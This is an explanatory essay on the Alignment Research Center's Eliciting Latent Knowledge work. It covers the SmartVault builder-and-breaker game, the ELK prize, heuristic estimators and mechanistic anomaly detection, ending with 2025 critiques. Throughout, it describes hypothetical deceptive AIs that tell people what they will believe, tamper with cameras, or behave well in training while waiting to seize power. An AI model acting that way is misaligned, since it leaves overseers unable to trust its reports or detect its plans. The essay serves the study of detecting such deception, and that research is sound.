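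More sensors would help in many cases, but perhaps not all. In the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, Christiano imagined an AI that secretly fills the room with tiny machines that replace every object with a convincing copy. If somebody broke an egg to check, the machines would make a cracking sound and produce a yolk. He claimed that such failures were possible but did not estimate how likely they were.

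### What better human judges would change

Much of the 2021 report is a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for a case in which it fails. The builder first suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and label the results. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, the watchers may never think of it, so a reporter that simulates them will be wrong. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every weakness. This reporter gets every training example right, but still misses tampering that relies on physics no human knows.

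The next step is to use debate and amplification to train AI assistants that could teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues assume that these methods work as well as anyone could hope and that the assistants are honest. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments that train a neural network, while people and their assistants learn by forming hypotheses, running experiments and weighing arguments. The researchers see no particular reason why both ways of learning should reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. A future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. So the breaker proposes a reporter that simulates people who are as well informed as the available computation allows. This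 reporter passes every test those people can set but misses tampering that relies on something only the predictor has learned.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objected that this was the only counterexample offered to either method, and that it was hard to see why the owner of a diamond would care so much about keeping up with less careful AI. The objection seems right about the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues were thinking of a world in which AIs with incomprehensible plans are so effective that somebody will have strong reasons to build them. The objection is also right that their argument is narrow, since the argument gives no reason to think that debate produces wrong answers.

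They had set that question aside on purpose. They explain that Christiano had spent some time on possible obstacles to debate and amplification, and now thought that the most severe difficulties arise even if the methods work. A footnote lists about ten examples of that earlier thinking, including obfuscated arguments. A year after he and Barnes had described that problem, he still considered it less severe than the problem of knowledge that people can't reach, as he had in his reply to Shah.

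Imitative generalization does no better in the game. It might find the best model of the world that the budget allows, but that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", or the words may have different meanings in it. People could then predict the video perfectly without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe.

The builder's remaining ideas are penalties meant to make the human simulator score worse than the translator in training. A penalty on computing time looks promising, because simulating a person's reasoning takes a lot of computation, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already done. However, a reporter can sometimes work out what a person will believe before it can work out what is true. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once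 the camera has been tampered with, a reporter can tell that people will think the diamond is safe. An honest reporter has to keep computing until it knows whether the theft takes place, so the penalty favours the dishonest one.

### The prize

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. A proposal qualified for a prize if it escaped every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winners, so none of them solved the problem in the worst case.

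One winner, by Sam Marks, relied on continuity. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the thief raises a false screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. The video shows the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. Because the thefts hardly differ, a direct translator gives nearly the same answers throughout, while a human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that represents the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes what it describes, so a direct translator's answers would jump too.

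Many entrants suggested using debates or AI assistants to produce better labels. ARC replied that the human simulator it had in mind already imitated people with that kind of help, repeated many times. It acknowledged that such a simulator might be too slow or complex to learn, or might always give the right answer, but said someone would have to show this.

### Preparing for the worst

The stories about vaults and atoms can make ELK look like a problem that real systems might never have. Christiano and his colleagues noticed that people who were optimistic about alignment tended to have one of two hopes. Some expected honest answers to easy questions to carry over to hard ones without much trouble. Others thought people could use debate and similar methods to train weaker AIs, which would help solve alignment before ELK became serious. The report doesn't rule out either hope, and it even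 recommends pushing debate and amplification as far as possible in practice, because better-informed judges would catch many bad reporters. Christiano and his colleagues wanted a worst-case solution so that survival wouldn't depend on either hope. Christiano put the chance that such a solution exists at about 50%.

Flint had raised a deeper objection in 2020, arguing that the whole difficulty comes from building AI by search, in which people set up a test and keep whatever scores well on it. Engineers instead design aeroplanes and microwave ovens, and know why the parts work. If search leads to systems whose honesty nobody can judge from the outside, Flint argued, researchers should remember that there are other ways to build things.

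Christiano agreed that the success of design elsewhere was a reason for hope, but in AI, design was doing much worse than search. He thought the gap might close if AI systems became the designers. Until then, he saw his job as preparing for the worst with respect to search, and he would fall back on design if that looked hopeless enough. He didn't dispute that search was the source of the trouble, but he expected people to use it anyway, so the disagreement was more about where to put research effort than about whether the problem is real.

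One idea that the 2021 report left open was to look inside the system for the reasons a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator and a human simulator may both give consistent answers, the translator because it describes the same world each time and the simulator because it follows what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues expected any attempt to define such reasons to run into old philosophical problems, but they thought that having two specific reporters to tell apart gave them a new way to approach them.

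## Heuristic arguments as a way to read a model's reasons

This idea became ARC's main work over the following year. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 ARC post, Christiano wrote that examining the reasons for consistency had been the top candidate for solving ELK, and that ARC now focused on it almost entirely.

The plan needs a definition of "reason" that a computer can work with. Something in a neural network's weights produces its prediction that a camera will go on showing a diamond, but ARC didn't expect anyone to be able to prove this for a complex network, so it wanted a weaker kind of argument that would still explain the prediction. Christiano was interested in such questions before he worked on debate, and wrote about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in 2014.

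### What a heuristic estimator does

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a comparison with proof. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number:

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ)

The estimator outputs a best guess at X based on the arguments it is given, and it must do so even when there are none. No single argument settles the estimate. If Alice gives a reason to think X is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimator has to combine the two.

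The default guess comes from the presumption of independence. If nobody has pointed out a connection between X and Y, the estimator assumes that

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

where E stands for the expected value. The mathematician Terence Tao had described essentially the same rule in 2012, and Christiano and his co-authors don't present it as new. They ask whether anyone can turn it into an algorithm that accepts good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

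### Twin primes near one million

Twin primes are two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number x near one million has about a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime, since the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability 1/13.8², or about 0.0052.

But the two numbers are connected, as AMS's *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?* explains. If x is odd, x + 2 is odd too. If the two were independent, both would be odd with probability 1/4, but the true probability is 1/2, so the estimate doubles. For divisibility by 3, independence gives a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is a multiple. Out of every three consecutive values of x, one is a multiple of 3 and another makes x + 2 a multiple, so the true probability is 1/3, which is three-quarters of 4/9. The same reasoning for 5 gives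 3/5 instead of 16/25, a factor of 15/16.

| Connections included | New factor | Estimated density of twin primes near one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0052 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 0.0105 |
| Also by 3 | 3/4 | 0.0079 |
| Also by 5 | 15/16 | 0.0074 |
| By all primes | – | 0.0069 |

Each prime p above 2 contributes a factor of 1 − 1/(p − 1)². The product of these factors and 2 is about 1.3203, the constant Brent gives in *twin primes and primes*.

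Each step in the table replaces an assumption of independence with a connection that somebody has noticed, but none of them proves anything about how many twin primes there are. The final formula seems to agree with actual counts, but an unnoticed connection could still overturn it. For the pair x and x + 1, the starting guess is also 0.0052, but the first correction reduces it to zero because one of the two numbers is always even.

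Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ shows how far an estimate can fall. The basic method gives a probability of 1 that the equation has solutions in positive whole numbers, and predicts about three with a and b up to a million. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and more careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. An estimator's probabilities therefore account only for chance, not for the possibility that someone will find a better argument.

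### Six properties and a negative square

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Once it has seen a proof that X is at least 0, it never puts X below 0, whatever else it sees.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
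- Repeating or rearranging arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, cumulant propagation, has every one except respect for proofs. It works through a calculation step by step, tracking averages and some of the correlations between quantities, and treats the other correlations as zero.

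For example, suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how closely they move together, is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. Nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, so the method sets it to 0 and gets

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

which is impossible, because a square can't be negative. Two quantities so closely tied to Y are probably tied to each other. If the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the answer becomes 0.42. This case is cheap to repair, but for more complicated correlations the researchers knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. They could simply replace negative answers with 0, but that would throw away what the method had learned, and the estimates would no longer add up.

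Another approach is to run the program on 1,000 random inputs and count the results. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that this can be more convincing than a heuristic argument, because an overlooked connection can't make it wrong. But sampling doesn't show why the program behaves as it does, and it would give the same answer if somebody had scrambled the code so that nobody could follow it. It is also impractical for very rare events, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Christiano and his co-authors wanted an estimator that works from the program's structure, and hoped to use it on neural networks both to estimate the risk of rare failures and to solve ELK.

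### Explaining why the camera shows a diamond

ARC calls the second use mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault example, a network predicts what the vault's camera will show. People first collect cases in which they are confident that the diamond stayed in place. An algorithm then tries to explain, in terms of the network's weights, why the network predicts a diamond in those cases. When the network predicts a diamond for a new plan, the algorithm checks whether that explanation still applies.

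If the network models physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same between frames. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture looks the same even though the atoms have changed, so the usual explanation fails. ARC argues that it would fail even for a replica that was correct down to the last atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same.

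A real network would probably have many overlapping mechanisms, and the training cases might include a little tampering. Suppose honest mechanisms account for 99.99% of the predicted diamonds and tampering for 0.01%, and people are confident that tampering accounts for less than 0.1%. The algorithm has no way to identify the honest mechanisms, so it checks every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 99.9% of the cases. One of these parts leaves out tampering. If a new prediction depends on tampering, that part can't explain it, and the algorithm raises an alarm. None of these parts can leave out all the honest mechanisms, because the remainder would explain only 0.01% of the cases. However, the algorithm will also raise an alarm when a prediction depends on an honest mechanism that is rare enough to leave out.

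Interpretability research usually tries to help people understand a network, but a computer could check a heuristic argument without anyone having to read it, even if the network reasoned in terms alien to people. The argument would be uncertain, whereas formal verification requires certainty. People would still have to vouch for the original cases and decide how to respond to an alarm. In debate, a judge has to follow the argument along at least one path. This contrast with debate is an inference from the two methods, but it fits Christiano's concern about knowledge that people can't reach by breaking questions down.

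### Debate between selective arguers

Christiano and his co-authors compare heuristic arguments with debate in an appendix on cherry-picking. A valid proof brings people closer to the truth whoever supplies it, but someone who carefully selects heuristic arguments can make an estimate much worse. Adding a second debater who argues the other way doesn't always correct this, and the appendix describes an infinite sum for which it fails.

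A smaller version of the problem is a sum of 300 terms, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1, so the total is 0. The estimator counts each term as 0 until somebody works it out. One debater wants a high estimate and reveals only +2s, while the other wants a low one and reveals only −1s. After 50 turns each, the estimate is 100 − 50 = 50, although neither has said anything false. The first debater eventually runs out of +2s in this finite sum, but never does in the infinite version, so there the estimate grows without limit even though the true total is finite.

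Christiano and his co-authors concluded in the appendix that having debaters compete doesn't fix cherry-picking, and that anyone who relies on untrusted arguments must also consider how those arguments were chosen. They thought the problem affected only badly behaved quantities. They wrote that if it also affected ordinary ones, it would call the whole project into question.

The appendix doesn't mention obfuscated arguments, and its example differs from them because every argument in it is true and no debater has to find a hidden error. But the appendix does suggest that Christiano wasn't proposing heuristic arguments to fix debate.

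The paper also discusses interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker checker of a claim whose proof is too long to write out. The prover may need exponential computing power, so Christiano and his co-authors were willing to accept much weaker guarantees if the method could work with provers of realistic power. Barnes and Christiano had found the same gap between theory and practice in debate's PSPACE theorem, though the connection isn't made in the passage.

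### Supervisors that Christiano still wanted

Christiano still saw value in using AI to help human judges. In his question-and-answer session in spring 2021, someone asked which safety research had reduced the risk of catastrophe. Christiano imagined a sudden jump in computing power that made AI dangerous at once. He thought the leading labs would then want to train on human feedback, using the best evaluations they could find. He expected earlier discussion of debate and amplification to have a "moderate positive impact" on how well the labs used AI in those evaluations.

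One of the two bodies of work Christiano was proudest of was the theory that led to iterated amplification, then to a clear picture of its limits, and then to his new project. He also said he had recently come to think that models telling people what they want to hear, which is the worry behind ELK, made up a larger share of the long-term problem than he had imagined.

On 11 December 2022, about two weeks after the post on anomaly detection, Christiano had a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano described a planning AI that proposes actions and supervisor AIs that help people evaluate a random sample of them. In his version, the planner and the supervisor are two outputs of the same network and see the same data. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn to plan years ahead while its supervisors could judge only the next day. Christiano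 asked what would teach the planner this skill without teaching it to the supervisors too.

He said his work concerned cases in which the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use when answering questions. So he still meant to rely on AI supervisors.

### Can an algorithm tell good surprises from bad ones?

According to ARC's post, Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible under any plan. He was still optimistic, for three reasons. ARC had some ideas for finding explanations, such as learning a network's features and using those features to work backwards through the network. The cases where those ideas failed looked like cases where training couldn't produce an honest reporter even with correct labels, so they would be a problem for any approach to ELK. And if finding explanations were the only problem left,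 ARC would have turned ELK into a purely algorithmic question.

Christiano thought a further problem arises when people want the AI to do something new. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the original cases, an AI that stops a robber with a clever new defence also keeps the diamond on camera for an unusual reason. A commenter called Vaniver wrote under Christiano's forum copy of the post that important cases typically look more like this one.

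ARC's suggested answer uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI defends the diamond, the diamond's safety is the common cause of both readings. If a robber tampers with both sensors, each reading has its own explanation, but the diamond's safety no longer explains why they agree. An algorithm could look for that difference. ARC had mostly put the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

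David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, explained why he had become sceptical in the 2025 series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In the post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagined a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots and an honest AI that builds its own swarm to shoot them down. He found it hard to believe that an algorithm could count this defence as the usual reason for seeing a diamond while still treating camera tampering as unusual. His colleagues agreed that there would be some false alarms but mostly expected them in strange cases, whereas Matolcsi feared that a new type of drill might trigger one.

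By then ARC had another proposal for detecting tampering, which was to delete some of the actions in an AI's plan and see whether the cameras still agreed. If the plan was honest, the robber might get away with the diamond, but all the cameras would show that it was gone. If the plan involved tampering, one camera might show a diamond while another showed an empty pedestal. Matolcsi called this clever, but he didn't see what it had to do with heuristic arguments. It also fails if the robber is the one tampering. An honest AI would then have to defend every camera, and deleting half of its actions would leave half the cameras showing a false picture. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

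ARC had also hoped to detect an AI that behaves well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it tries to seize power, its answers depend on a new strategic choice, which ARC hoped would count as a different mechanism. Matolcsi replied that such an AI might be acting for the same reason in both cases, which is to gain the most power in the long run.

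His chess example seems more damaging, because it leaves no doubt about what an anomaly is. ARC often studies a simpler problem in which people trust a slow model but not a fast one. The algorithm has to flag any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, without running the slow model. In his example, the fast model is a strong chess network and the slow one searches every possible line of play. They often choose the same move, but Matolcsi couldn't imagine which parts of the network would correspond to which parts of the search. Without such a correspondence, there would be no explanation of their agreement to check new moves against.

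### Where the programme stood in 2025

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continued the search for general rules of heuristic estimation and found few earlier attempts to formalise them. According to Matolcsi, ARC still had nothing close to a working algorithm for anomaly detection, which worried him more than any of the theoretical obstacles.

Other researchers have tested the goal without ARC's kind of explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), they trained detectors on the internal activity of language models that give wrong answers in certain contexts. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers thought such methods might be useful in low-stakes settings but weren't ready for high-stakes ones. These results are only weak evidence about heuristic arguments,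 since the detectors looked for unusual activity and didn't try to explain normal activity.

An ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that the objections were serious. The main ones included false alarms and "empirical regularities", facts about the world that a network learns from data and that no analysis of its weights can derive. The researcher said Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all of the objections.

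In the short term, ARC had the more limited aim of developing a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought this would probably be useful for something even if the plans for anomaly detection changed. Matolcsi doubted that ARC could get far without dealing with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with them, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data. The researcher still preferred to define explanation first, but now thought ARC should work on both problems partly in parallel.
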